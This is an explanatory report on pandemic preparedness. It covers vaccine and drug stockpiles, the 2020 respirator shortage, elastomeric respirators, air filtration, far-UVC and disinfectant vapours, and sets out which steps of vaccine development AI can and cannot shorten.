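After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government worried that terrorists might obtain smallpox, which the world had eradicated about two decades earlier. The government had about 15 million doses of an old vaccine. In November it ordered 155 million new doses from the manufacturer Acambis, and a few months later Aventis Pasteur donated tens of millions of old doses it had in storage. Researchers also found that they could dilute the old vaccine fivefold and still get a good response. By December 2002, 15 months after the attacks, officials said they could vaccinate every American in an emergency.

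The US eventually bought well over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for more than US$1 billion, according to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Few other vaccines could match that pace, because doctors had already used smallpox vaccine for generations and nobody doubted that it worked. Even so, US regulators did not license the new version until 2007.

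Stockpiled vaccine can expire before it is needed. The US once held about 20 million doses of Jynneos, a later smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. When mpox began spreading around the world in May 2022, nearly all of those doses had expired. About 2,400 usable doses were left, enough for 1,200 people. The government owned more vaccine in Denmark, but a factory still had to put much of it into vials.

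Poorer countries had no mpox vaccine stockpile until 2026. In June 2024 the board of Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in those countries, agreed to set one up if WHO cleared a suitable vaccine and donors provided the money. WHO cleared Jynneos that September, and the board approved the stockpile in July 2025, according to Gavi's *How a new global vaccine stockpile will help*. It launched on 27 August 2026 and was due to begin operating the following month (Gavi, 2026), 27 months after the board's first decision, even though the vaccine was already on the market.

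Any country can request doses from the mpox vaccine stockpile during an outbreak. Countries eligible for Gavi's support receive them free, while richer countries get them just as quickly but must pay afterwards. Gavi funds the stockpile, and WHO, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and Médecins Sans Frontières coordinate it. When the stockpile launched, Gavi had not announced how many doses it would hold, according to Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026). Without that number, nobody can judge how large an outbreak the stockpile could handle.

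Stocks of vaccine against H5N1 bird flu are small. In late 2024 the US planned to have 10 million doses ready by the following spring, and the UK ordered 5 million. Canada bought 500,000 in early 2025. At two doses each, those amounts would cover about 1.5% of Americans, under 4% of Britons and 0.6% of Canadians. Governments intend these doses for people at high risk, such as poultry workers, while factories make a vaccine matched to the pandemic strain. The stored vaccine might protect less well if the virus has changed.

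Influenza drugs are easier to store. The most widely stockpiled is oseltamivir, whose capsules last about ten years. The UK spent £424 million on it. In a 2014 review, Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The UK also wrote off £74 million worth of the drug after the 2009 pandemic, mainly because the health service could not show that it had stored it properly.

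### The respirator shortage of 2020

An N95 is a disposable respirator that filters out at least 95% of test particles. It seals against the face, whereas air leaks around the edges of a surgical mask. Demand for N95s and their European equivalents caused a worldwide shortage within the first month of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Reusable respirators as personal protective equipment in clinical practice*. Project N95, an American charity set up to find reliable suppliers for hospitals, describes diverted shipments and large numbers of counterfeits.

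In March 2020 the US Strategic National Stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s. The government thought the country might need 3.5 billion masks and respirators in a year-long pandemic. It had released about 85 million N95s from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them.

The main reason was a lack of money. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) explains that the stockpile's job was to hold products with no commercial market, such as smallpox vaccine. It had no specific mandate to buy protective equipment, so it depended on occasional emergency funds to do so. Snyder-Beattie later said the main problem was that there were too few respirators, correcting his interview, in which he, like many people, had blamed expired masks with broken straps.

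Producers needed most of a year to catch up. 3M, the largest American manufacturer, raised its US output from about 35 million N95s a month in the spring of 2020 to about 95 million by the end of the year. Output of simpler masks grew faster. China's daily output of masks of all kinds rose about twelvefold in February 2020, partly because factories were reopening after a holiday, but fewer than 2% of them were N95s. Production of the filter fabric was the hardest to expand because few companies owned the machines that make it.

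By 2022 the US stockpile had grown to about 540 million N95s. Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* estimates that this would last the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days if each used one a day. Many states have begun discarding the stocks they bought in 2020. During the 2026 Ebola outbreak, Good News Network reported that an American charity was sending more than 250,000 N95s to the DRC because health workers there were running out of protective equipment.

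### Disposable and reusable respirators

An *elastomeric respirator* has a soft rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters. The usual half-mask version covers the nose and mouth. Its main advantage is that one worker can use the same respirator for a whole pandemic.

Engineers describe a respirator's performance by its *protection factor*, the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means that 1% of the particles get in. Most of these leak through gaps around the edge, so fit usually matters more than the filter.

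The table combines figures from the Federation of American Scientists, Patel and colleagues, Snyder-Beattie and *The Four Pillars*, which sets out Snyder-Beattie's plan for defence against the worst pandemics.

| | Disposable N95 | Elastomeric half-mask |
|---|---|---|
| Protection factor US regulators assume | 10 | 10 |
| Protection factor in *The Four Pillars* | 10–100 | 100–1,000 or more |
| Price | About US$1 | US$20–40 |
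| Working life | About a day | Years, with new filters about every six months |
| Shelf life | About 5 years | 10–20 years for the facepiece, about 5 for typical filters |
| Fit | Needs individual testing, and reuse causes leaks | Seals more easily, but not over a beard |
| Storage space for an equal supply | 100% | 1.5% |

The first two rows measure protection differently. Regulators set their figure at roughly the level that at least 95% of wearers would get at work, while *The Four Pillars* gives what a respirator typically achieves. Experts at the meeting that Walker and colleagues describe thought elastomerics protect better because they leak less at the sides. That is plausible, but a planner who relies on a protection factor of 100 for every worker is assuming much better fit than regulators do.

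Elastomerics also cost less over time. Walker and colleagues cite estimates of US$30 to US$180 per person per year in a pandemic, compared with US$62.50 to US$392.50 for N95s.

Some elastomerics have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered, which makes breathing easier but means an infected wearer can still spread the virus. Newer models without the valve filter the air in both directions. If everyone wears one and each cuts particles by a factor of 100 in each direction, people inhale 100 × 100, or 10,000, times fewer particles from each other. With the regulators' factor of 10, the reduction is a hundredfold.

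### How much protection a worker needs

Patel and colleagues studied what would keep essential services running during an extremely severe pandemic. They imagined a lethal airborne virus with infections doubling every 3.43 days, the rate in China's Hubei province just after the 2020 lockdown began. They estimated that the US has about 16 million vital workers. Starting from a single infection, the virus would reach half of them after about 23 doublings, or 79 days. A vaccine developed in 100 days would be too late, even without the additional 30 days they allowed for production and distribution.

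They then derived a rule for the protection needed in a shared room:

*P*ᵢ × *P*ₒ × *λ* ≥ *d* × *I* × *r* × *b* × *t* / *x*

On the left, *P*ᵢ is the protection factor for air breathed in, *P*ₒ is the factor for air breathed out, and *λ* is the rate at which the room loses live virus through ventilation, filtration, disinfection and natural decay. The right side represents the danger. It is the product of the number of people per cubic metre (*d*), the share who are infectious (*I*), the virus each infectious person sheds per hour (*r*), the air a worker breathes per hour (*b*) and the hours spent in the room (*t*), divided by the dose that causes infection (*x*).

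The three terms on the left multiply, so more of one can make up for less of another. As an invented example, suppose the right side is 10,000 and the room clears the virus at a rate of 1 per hour. Respirators with a factor of 100 in both directions would be just enough. If the factor were only 10 in both directions, the room would have to clear the virus at a rate of 100 per hour, far beyond ordinary ventilation. Raising the rate from 1 to 3.5 per hour would lower the required respirator factor from 100 to about 53 in both directions.

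Patel and colleagues recommend valveless elastomerics for every vital worker and 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in every vital workplace. An *equivalent air change* is any treatment that removes or kills as much airborne virus as replacing the room's air once would. Their model assumes that workers never take off a respirator indoors and eat only outside or at home. Workers can't be expected to do this for 130 days, so planners need a margin above these figures.

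Disposable respirators might not be enough in such a pandemic. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis finding that N95s would not protect indoor workers from a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as the 1918 influenza. Even elastomeric respirators might not give enough protection against an organism that grew in soil and dust. For that case, Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes of filtered shelters, and answering basic questions about how well shelters and protective equipment would perform.

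### Equipping a country's essential workers

The cost depends heavily on which workers count as essential. Patel and colleagues count 16 million, based on a 2007 government estimate adjusted for labour force growth, while the Federation of American Scientists counts 50 million. The table compares both figures for a 150-day pandemic, assuming one N95 per worker per day, or one elastomeric respirator per worker plus 16% for loss and damage. For 50 million workers that comes to 58 million elastomerics, the stockpile that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific recommended for the US.

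| | 16 million workers | 50 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| N95s needed | 2.4 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Cost at US$1 each | US$2.4 billion | US$7.5 billion |
| Production time at 95 million a month | 25 months | 79 months |
| Elastomerics needed | 18.6 million | 58 million |
| Cost at US$20–40 each | US$370–740 million | US$1.2–2.3 billion |
| Monthly output to finish in 12 months | 1.5 million | 4.8 million |

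The N95 production times are based on the rate that 3M's American factories reached after most of a year of expansion. Production by other companies would shorten these times, but even at three times 3M's rate, supplying 50 million workers would take more than two years.

Making 4.8 million elastomeric respirators a month would be a large increase for a niche product, but the equipment is ordinary. Snyder-Beattie describes a model moulded as a single piece of silicone. A mould that produced one facepiece every two minutes for 20 hours a day would make about 18,000 a month, so 270 moulds could meet the target. The respirators would also need 116 million filters, two for each, and experience in 2020 suggests that filter material would be harder to obtain than silicone. If factories needed six months to install equipment and get approval, the whole order would take about 18 months.

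Not everyone can wear an elastomeric respirator. Gryphon recommended that a tenth of a stockpile be *powered air-purifying respirators*, which use a battery-driven fan to blow filtered air into a mask or hood. Some of these work with beards and religious headwear. *The Four Pillars* prices them at US$600 to US$2,500 each, so equipping 5 million workers would cost US$3 billion to US$12.5 billion, more than the elastomerics for everyone else. Reducing the price of powered respirators would therefore save more money than reducing the price of elastomerics.

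Snyder-Beattie's smaller plan calls for 30 million elastomeric respirators for the US by the end of 2027, for less than US$500 million, or under US$17 each. They would reach critical workers within 24 hours of an emergency. At today's prices the order would cost US$600 million to US$1.2 billion, so the budget depends on cheaper manufacturing. Snyder-Beattie expects to cut the price to US$10 each by using food-grade silicone, simplifying the design and ordering in bulk. At that price, he says, a philanthropist could equip all of Norway for about US$50 million.

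With about a year left, factories would have to deliver 2.5 million a month to meet the deadline. Open Philanthropy also helped fund Patel and colleagues' report, so the two are not fully independent, though RAND says its donors did not influence the findings.

A government may take longer to decide on a respirator stockpile than manufacturers take to deliver it. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- to three-year campaign to persuade a single government to commit to one. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US could avoid central purchasing by requiring employers that receive federal emergency funds to keep one reusable respirator per critical worker on site. Each is about the size of a large coffee mug, and workers would have them on the first day. Employers could also comply by paying a manufacturer for the right to fast delivery, which would reduce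 storage costs but leave workers exposed until the respirators arrived.

### Fit, expiry and unused stock

American employers normally have to run a respiratory protection programme, with medical checks and fit tests, before issuing these respirators to staff. The workplace safety regulator relaxed such rules during COVID-19, and the Federation of American Scientists wants it to say in advance when it would do so again. That would speed up distribution, but respirators worn without a fit test are more likely to leak. In a National Safety Council case study, Blueprint Biosecurity's director for protective equipment advises employers to fit staff with respirators and train them before a pandemic.

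Snyder-Beattie says the newest elastomeric respirator fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt. If so, 5 million of 50 million workers would still need another size or model. Walker and colleagues' experts agreed that elastomerics are easier to fit than N95s. But they warned that workers outside hospitals may struggle to keep a good seal because they have no occupational health team.

Discomfort is another reason protection fails. Elastomeric respirators muffle speech and collect moisture. Blueprint Biosecurity and Gryphon Scientific's *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024) describes how poor design reduced the protection people got from their equipment. In a 2021 survey, about half of health workers preferred elastomeric or powered respirators to N95s, but hospital staff may be unusually willing to wear them. One speaker at a 2026 bird flu workshop, reported in the National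 Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), warned that voluntary schemes depend on farm workers wearing respirators they dislike, with nobody checking the fit. *Innovating Respirators* concludes that no current product combines high protection, comfort, a universal fit and a low price.

The field evidence is also thinner than the laboratory evidence. Randomised trials in hospitals have mostly found little difference in infections between staff given N95s and those given surgical masks. But many of the volunteers wore their masks or respirators only near patients and could catch a virus from a colleague or at home, so the trials are weak evidence about people who wear a respirator all day because their lives depend on it. Nobody has tested elastomerics on a whole workforce during an epidemic, and the evidence for them comes from physics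 and simulated work.

Expiry is easier to manage. A government official told Canada's House of Commons that the country's emergency stockpile cannot send out expired medical devices. Managers can avoid this by selling older N95s to hospitals and replacing them. That is harder with elastomerics, because few hospitals use them. Walker and colleagues therefore want hospitals to adopt elastomerics for everyday work, which would also keep manufacturers in business. They also want the government to spread its purchases over the product's shelf life.

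Keeping a stock of unused elastomeric respirators costs little. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost to employers at about US$3 per worker per year, or US$150 million a year for 50 million workers. Snyder-Beattie estimates 50 cents a year, because he assumes a US$10 respirator that lasts 20 years. He says tests so far support a 20-year life but would like more testing. Until that is done, a buyer should budget for replacing typical filters after five years and facepieces after ten.

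### Filtering the air in buildings

Clean air protects people who have taken off a respirator or never had one. A filter traps particles as a fan pushes air through it, and the clean air mixes with the rest of the air in the room. If nobody is adding more virus, the share left in the air after an hour is *e*^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of equivalent air changes in that hour. One air change removes 63% of the virus, two remove 86% and three remove 95%.

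An infected person in a room keeps adding virus to the air, so the virus settles at a level that depends on how fast the room clears. If the room already clears at one air change per hour, adding 2.5 more reduces that level by 71%. A room 10 metres square and 3 metres high holds 300 cubic metres of air, so the extra 2.5 air changes would require 750 cubic metres of filtered air an hour. Several portable units could supply this without any building work.

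*Air Safety to Combat Global Catastrophic Biorisks* estimates that installing ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light on a large scale would cut the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. That reduction is useful but far smaller than a good respirator provides. An infected person who would otherwise infect 15 others would still infect about five, and the epidemic would keep growing. Three successive cuts of that size would reduce spread by 97%, so clean air works best together with respirators, isolation and vaccines.

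Central ventilation systems are hard to upgrade quickly because their fans and ducts can carry only a limited amount of air. Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Deployment of In-Room Air Filtration Systems for Pandemic Resilience*, modelled how quickly people could protect critical workplaces with improvised filters instead. Their main example was the Corsi-Rosenthal box, a household fan taped to a cube of furnace filters, but they also considered reusing industrial filters from coal plants.

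In one model, global coverage with protective equipment took about five years. North America, Northern Europe and Eastern Europe came close to full coverage in about one year, and most other regions took much longer. Newly manufactured equipment provided most of the protection, even when people reused as much existing equipment as possible.

Ng and colleagues aimed for ten times as much clean air as COVID-19 guidance recommended, a much higher target than Patel and colleagues' 2.5 air changes. A country that could count on good respirators would need fewer filters and could finish installing them sooner. But it would have to finish nearly five times faster than the best regions in the model to be done in the 79 days before half of vital workers caught the virus. Filters for the most important workplaces therefore need to be in place before an outbreak.

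Air-cleaning equipment installed before a pandemic can reduce colds, influenza and smoke exposure every year, which respirators stored in a warehouse do not. Owners must keep paying for electricity and new filters, and those who switch the fans off to save money will have less protection than planned.

### Far-UVC

Ultraviolet light kills microbes by damaging their genetic material and proteins. Conventional germicidal lamps, which hospitals have used for decades, can also burn skin and eyes, so installers put them inside ducts or aim them across the room above people's heads. *Far-UVC* has a shorter wavelength, about 200 to 235 nanometres. The dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, so far-UVC lamps may be safe to shine directly on people.

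Far-UVC lamps can have a very large effect on airborne microbes. *Exploring Far-UVC* cites a study in which the lamps had the same effect as 184 air changes per hour. The US recommendation is at least five for ordinary rooms and 20 for operating theatres. *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* reports a smaller effect, with about 98% of airborne bacteria inactivated in five minutes. That is equivalent to roughly 47 air changes per hour, many times what most filters achieve.

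Much less is known about how many infections this would prevent. People who share an office may infect each other at close range before the light has time to work, or catch the virus on the way home. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?*, a sceptical review from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, suggests that germicidal ultraviolet light in general may cut transmission by 30% to 75%, though its effect in real buildings is very uncertain. A trial of conventional lamps in four Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in its main measure of respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Far-UVC reaches more of the air that people breathe and might do better, but this has yet to be shown.

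Far-UVC also raises safety questions. It turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals indoors. In slides on *Far-UVC light for reducing microbial bioburden in cleanrooms*, David Welch of Columbia University considers the ozone manageable with a ventilation system and expects only minor effects on the skin's natural bacteria. But cleanrooms have strong ventilation, and workers there cover most of their skin. A crowded classroom with closed windows would be a harder test. Researchers also have little evidence on the effects of years of exposure.

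Blueprint Biosecurity's *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (2025) sets out the research needed to settle these questions, giving priority to installation designs, biological effects, indoor air quality and trials in real buildings. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, an article by Blueprint's staff in Works in Progress, explains that companies have little reason to pay for such trials because competitors could use the results to sell similar lamps. Governments or charities will probably have to fund them. No US agency has clear authority over the lamps, so a manufacturer with good data may not know which agency to show it to.

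Supply would limit a rapid rollout of far-UVC lamps more than installation, because electricians can mount them quickly. The only practical source of far-UVC today is a krypton-chloride lamp with an optical filter that blocks more harmful wavelengths. Few companies make these lamps, and better production might cut their price to about a third of today's. Light-emitting diodes could eventually be far cheaper, but they may need another five to ten years and up to hundreds of millions of dollars of development. A government that wants far-UVC in most public buildings soon would have to plan around the existing lamps and start the infection trials now.

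### Disinfectant vapours as an emergency measure

If a pandemic came before filters and lamps were in place, people might disinfect the air with *glycol vapours*. Propylene glycol is used in theatrical fog, and gas companies use a related chemical, triethylene glycol, to dry natural gas. At low, invisible concentrations, the vapours appear to kill microbes by drying them out and disrupting their outer membranes. Snyder-Beattie says 1940s studies in military barracks found that the vapours reduced airborne pathogens by up to 10,000-fold. He expects a reduction of about 30-fold in a normal building, where air moves in and out.

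The main attraction of triethylene glycol is its supply. According to *The Four Pillars*, the US already makes enough each year to treat the air in all its industrial buildings continuously, with some left over for homes. Households could spread it with humidifiers or even a damp towel. Its safety record is good for short exposures, but Snyder-Beattie wants more research on people who breathe the vapour for months.

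He also says that nobody has worked out how to redirect the chemical from gas companies to workplaces and homes in an emergency. Planners could do that work in advance for little money. They would need to find out who holds the stocks, which machines can release a safe amount, and how a building manager would check the concentration.

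## Which steps AI can shorten and which it cannot

How much time AI can save on a defence depends on what limits the speed of each step. Planning how to redirect an industrial chemical in an emergency takes research, phone calls and writing, and AI could do much of that in days. It could not speed up a two-week sterility test or a vote in parliament in the same way.

| What sets the pace | Examples | What AI can do |
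|---|---|---|
| Thinking and paperwork | Vaccine design, trial protocols, data cleaning, applications to regulators | Much of the work, many times faster |
| Biology | Growing cells, animal studies, immune responses, infections during a trial | Reduce the number of experiments, but not hurry one that has begun |
| Physical construction | Factories, filling lines, respirators, air filters | Improve designs and schedules, and perhaps direct robots |
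| Institutions and consent | Budgets, ethics approval, sample-sharing agreements, volunteers | Prepare the documents on which people decide |

Some steps belong in two rows. The length of a sterility test depends on biology, for example, but regulators decide whether a factory may use a faster test.

### The rule for partial speed-ups

When AI speeds up only part of a project, the rest of the work limits the saving. If a share *s* of the work runs *k* times faster, the total time falls to this fraction of the original:

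(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The first term is the work AI leaves unchanged, and the second is the work it speeds up. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law.

If AI makes a third of the work in a 24-month project ten times faster, those eight months shrink to 0.8. The other 16 months of work stay the same, so the project takes 16.8 months. Even if AI did its third instantly, the project would take 16 months.

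| Share of a 24-month project that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 20 months | 16.8 months | 16.1 months | 16 months |
| Half | 18 months | 13.2 months | 12.1 months | 12 months |
| Nine tenths | 13.2 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.4 months |

The rule assumes that the steps happen one after another. If staff write a report while a trial is still running, writing it faster saves no time overall. It also assumes that the list of steps stays the same. AI could save far more time if it let developers skip a trial or avoid a failed attempt, and the most optimistic forecasts depend on this.

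Vaccine design shows how small the saving can be. An instant design would have cut Moderna's 342 days to 340.

The saving is larger in CEPI's schedule for an unknown pathogen, which takes at least 210 days. If AI removed the two days of design, a week of analysis from each of the two trials and the whole three-week review, it would save 37 days, or 18%, and leave 173. This estimate is too high, because officials would still need time to decide whether the vaccine's risks were acceptable.

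### Vaccine design

AI has most clearly saved time in designing *antigens*, the proteins that a vaccine shows to the immune system. According to CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*, researchers needed three months to design a stable antigen for Lassa virus, then only three weeks for Junín virus, another arenavirus. They now have designs for 15 arenaviruses, and Tim Endy, who leads CEPI's work on unknown pathogens, expects a design for a new one to take days or hours.

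These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because the team also knew much more about arenaviruses by the time it worked on Junín virus. Most of the designs still have to be shown to work in animals and people.

CEPI's work on H5N1 bird flu could save more time. Researchers used AI to predict how the virus might change as it adapted to humans, then designed antigens to match the predicted strains. If the predictions are good, developers can make a vaccine and run months of trials before the pandemic strain exists. Nobody will know how good the predictions are until such a strain appears.

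### Trial documents and data

Drug companies report large time savings on documents. A clinical study report, which gives regulators a trial's methods and results, is 500 to 3,000 pages long. Bichard and Mertensmeyer (2025), writing for a software company, say these reports used to take the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk 6 to 15 weeks. Its AI system now writes a first draft on the day the data arrive, and staff finalised 172 reports this way in two years. Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* reports that the time fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. The consultancy McKinsey reports a smaller gain from a tool it built with Merck, which cut the time from two or three weeks to three or four days.

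All three accounts come from businesses that sell such tools or services, and a ten-minute draft still needs checking. The effect on the whole process is also much smaller. In Outlook Business' *Novo Nordisk turns to AI and Bengaluru*, a Novo Nordisk executive says it used to take about 18 months to get from a trial's last patient visit to the first application, and that AI is cutting this "by months". The partial speed-up rule predicts this smaller effect, because ten weeks is only about an eighth of 18 months. Even an instant report would leave more than 15 months of other work.

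Before researchers can analyse a trial, staff have to find and correct missing or contradictory entries in its data. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025) tested an AI system on this task with ten experienced reviewers. The reviewers worked six times faster with the system, and their error rate fell from about 55% to 8%. The test was small, and all three researchers work for Octozi, which makes the system.

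Faster data cleaning would save a large company little time in an emergency. Pfizer had its COVID-19 trial data ready within 22 hours in 2020, so even an instant method would have saved less than a day. Smaller developers and public trial networks could gain several weeks, because they can't assign as many people to the job.

AI can also help confirm which volunteers fell ill. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes a test on 1,597 possible medical events from the DELIVER trial. An AI system classified the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to human reviewers, which cut manual work by 84% with 91% accuracy.

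The evidence on trial protocols is more mixed. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 trial coordinators extracted information from protocols faster and more accurately with AI. Writing a protocol is harder. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* (Wairimu, 2026) describes how CEPI and the health non-profit PATH invited companies to submit AI tools for the task and received ten proposals. Each shortlisted company had to produce a protocol and a consent form for the same imaginary outbreak. Several tools sped up the first draft, but experts had to do substantial work to fill the gaps. CEPI and PATH are planning a pilot to measure how much time the tools save.

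A fast first draft could have helped the organisers of the Bundibugyo vaccine trial, but they would still have needed approval from regulators and ethics committees.

Checking the AI's work also takes time. The review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* states that AI-assisted data cleaning requires documented human review and a record of what the software changed. Trial networks need to set up and test these tools in advance, or the checks could use up much of the time saved.

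### Regulatory review, sequencing and manufacturing

The evidence that AI speeds up regulatory review is mostly anecdotal. Buntz (2025), in *As FDA pushes agency-wide generative AI*, quotes a deputy director at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who said AI let them do tasks in minutes that used to take three days. The FDA's commissioner then ordered the whole agency to adopt generative AI tools. One official's experience with some tasks doesn't show how much sooner the agency reaches a decision. The greater benefit in a pandemic may be that short-staffed regulators could review more vaccines at once.

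AI already does most of SecureBio's review of suspicious sequencing results, so further time savings will have to come mainly from other steps. AI can also help decide which viruses to watch. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat describes a University of California, Davis system called VISTA that identifies viral strains with a high potential to jump between species.

The use of AI in manufacturing is still mostly at the planning stage. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*, CEPI wants regional manufacturers to use AI under the strategy that begins in 2027. The plan includes a "Pandemic Preparedness Engine", a kind of ChatGPT for vaccine developers. Such a system might suggest better conditions for growing a viral vector, but technicians would still have to grow a batch to test the suggestion.

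### Limits set by the body and by infections

AI cannot shorten the two to three weeks that a full immune response takes, or the wait between doses. It also cannot make side effects appear sooner, so a trial that follows participants for four weeks will miss a reaction that begins six weeks after vaccination.

Phase 3 trials also have to wait for infections. Suppose each of the 15,000 people in a comparison group has a 0.1% weekly risk of falling ill. The group would have 15 cases a week, so reaching 150 cases would take ten weeks. If AI forecasts helped researchers choose places where the risk was 0.2%, the wait would fall to five weeks.

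That would be a valuable saving, but forecasts are least reliable early in an outbreak, when researchers have to choose their sites.

More infections would have shortened Moderna's Phase 3 trial only slightly, because the two doses and the safety monitoring took about three of its roughly four months.

### Construction, institutions and consent

AI could shorten a factory project mainly by speeding up the work before and after construction. Moderna's plant in Laval took 49 months from agreement to first doses, including 15 months of construction. Speeding up the other 34 months tenfold would have cut the total to 18.4 months, but that is far too optimistic because those months included test batches and a regulator's licensing decision as well as planning and paperwork.

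Institutions can cause longer delays than the science does. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a measure of whether osteoporosis drugs work. Trials would otherwise have to wait for patients to break bones. Teslo blames the delay on data scattered among companies, weak funding and a slow, unclear approval process.

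Immune markers for vaccines could face the same obstacles. AI might find a promising marker in the combined data from many trials, but companies would first have to share their data, and regulators would then have to accept the marker.

Changing the rules can save time without any AI. Teslo notes that in Australia most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the organisers notify the regulator. In the US the FDA must review the plans as well. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites start about twice as fast, though this comes from informal interviews.

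Consent is harder to speed up, and perhaps it should not be sped up much. AI can translate a consent form or answer a volunteer's questions at any hour, but people need time to decide whether they trust the researchers. In eastern DRC, mistrust and violence slowed the Ebola response in ways that better documents would not have fixed.

### The case for much larger savings

The best-known case that AI will transform biology is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. They would work as virtual biologists, inventing methods and directing experiments through robots or human staff. He predicts that they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

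The argument rests on Amodei's view that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and mRNA vaccines, account for most progress. Many could have come years earlier, and the same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Most also don't depend on one another, so a larger supply of talent could pursue many at once.

Amodei accepts that experiments take a minimum amount of time, and is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* replies that even his 5-to-10-year forecast will only come true if experiments become much faster and data improves. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI to drug companies, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, he concedes that AI companies have not yet delivered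 on their big promises to benefit the world.

Amodei says regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first trial injection to the vaccine's authorisation. Two months after that injection, in mid-May 2020, Phase 2 had not begun, so regulators would have had to authorise the vaccine on early immune data, before anyone had established which antibody level protected people.

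CEPI's 100-day plan also allows about two months for human trials, so Amodei's figure is less radical than it sounds. But the time saved would come from regulators accepting weaker evidence, and AI would contribute only if it made that evidence more trustworthy.

### Whether models could replace trials

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei lists steps that simulation or analysis with AI may soon replace, including animal toxicity studies, dose finding and the validation of biological markers. He urges regulators to set standards for such methods now, so that they can adopt the methods as soon as they work.

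Some of these would save little time on a 100-day vaccine, because the plan already includes choosing the dose from earlier data and running toxicity studies alongside the first human trial. Amodei also suggests *synthetic control arms*, which use existing data in place of some volunteers in a comparison group. They would be risky in an outbreak, because the chance of infection can change greatly from week to week.

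Predicting the immune response would save much more time. CEPI's shortest schedule takes 98 days, or 14 weeks. If a model could use blood taken on day 7 to predict the day-21 response, it would save two weeks. If regulators accepted a model in place of the human trials, that would save eight weeks, and making the first batches would take five of the remaining six.

The model would have to predict both which antibodies people will make and whether those antibodies will protect them. Researchers can collect antibody data from any vaccinated volunteer, but data on protection are much scarcer because they require exposure to the virus. CEPI hopes computer models will help identify markers, but it considers the models' role in judging a vaccine's benefits and risks one of the harder problems for regulators.

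The best evidence so far comes from influenza. VaxSeer, an AI system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose better vaccine strains than WHO in 9 of 10 seasons, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. But scientists have collected data on influenza for decades, and the Secretariat warns that models trained on incomplete data can fail against new threats. Choosing a strain is also easier than predicting whether a new vaccine is safe and protective.

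The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) sensibly proposes that regulators state which uncertainty each trial is meant to resolve, and accept a model if it has proved accurate against real patients' outcomes. Regulators already ask for less evidence on some near-copies of existing biological drugs, because laboratory tests can show how similar the copy is. An updated vaccine against a familiar virus might qualify in the same way, but a first vaccine against an unfamiliar virus would not, because nobody could have checked the model's predictions for anything like it.

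Teslo adds that AI needs data from human trials to make better predictions, so slow trials also slow improvements in the models. Running more small trials before a pandemic would help with both problems.

### Whether better vaccines would need shorter trials

Amodei speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success and the length of its trial are separate matters. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 84% of Phase 3 trials, compared with an average of 58% for all diseases, because experiments on rats predict their effects unusually well. Those trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years.

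This argument is strong for diseases that develop slowly but weaker for epidemic vaccines. If a vaccine has 95% efficacy and the two groups are the same size, about 20 people in the comparison group fall ill for each one in the vaccinated group. At the usual statistical thresholds, about ten cases would be enough to show that the vaccine works at all, while a vaccine with 50% efficacy would need about 90. Better vaccines could therefore shorten the wait for enough infections, but not the time between doses or the monitoring for side effects.

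AI might also reduce the number of failed attempts. Suppose a developer can fund only one candidate at a time and each attempt takes two years. With the 16% chance of success that the Wellcome Trust estimated, the first working vaccine would take an average of 12.5 years. If AI raised the chance to 50%, the average would fall to four years.

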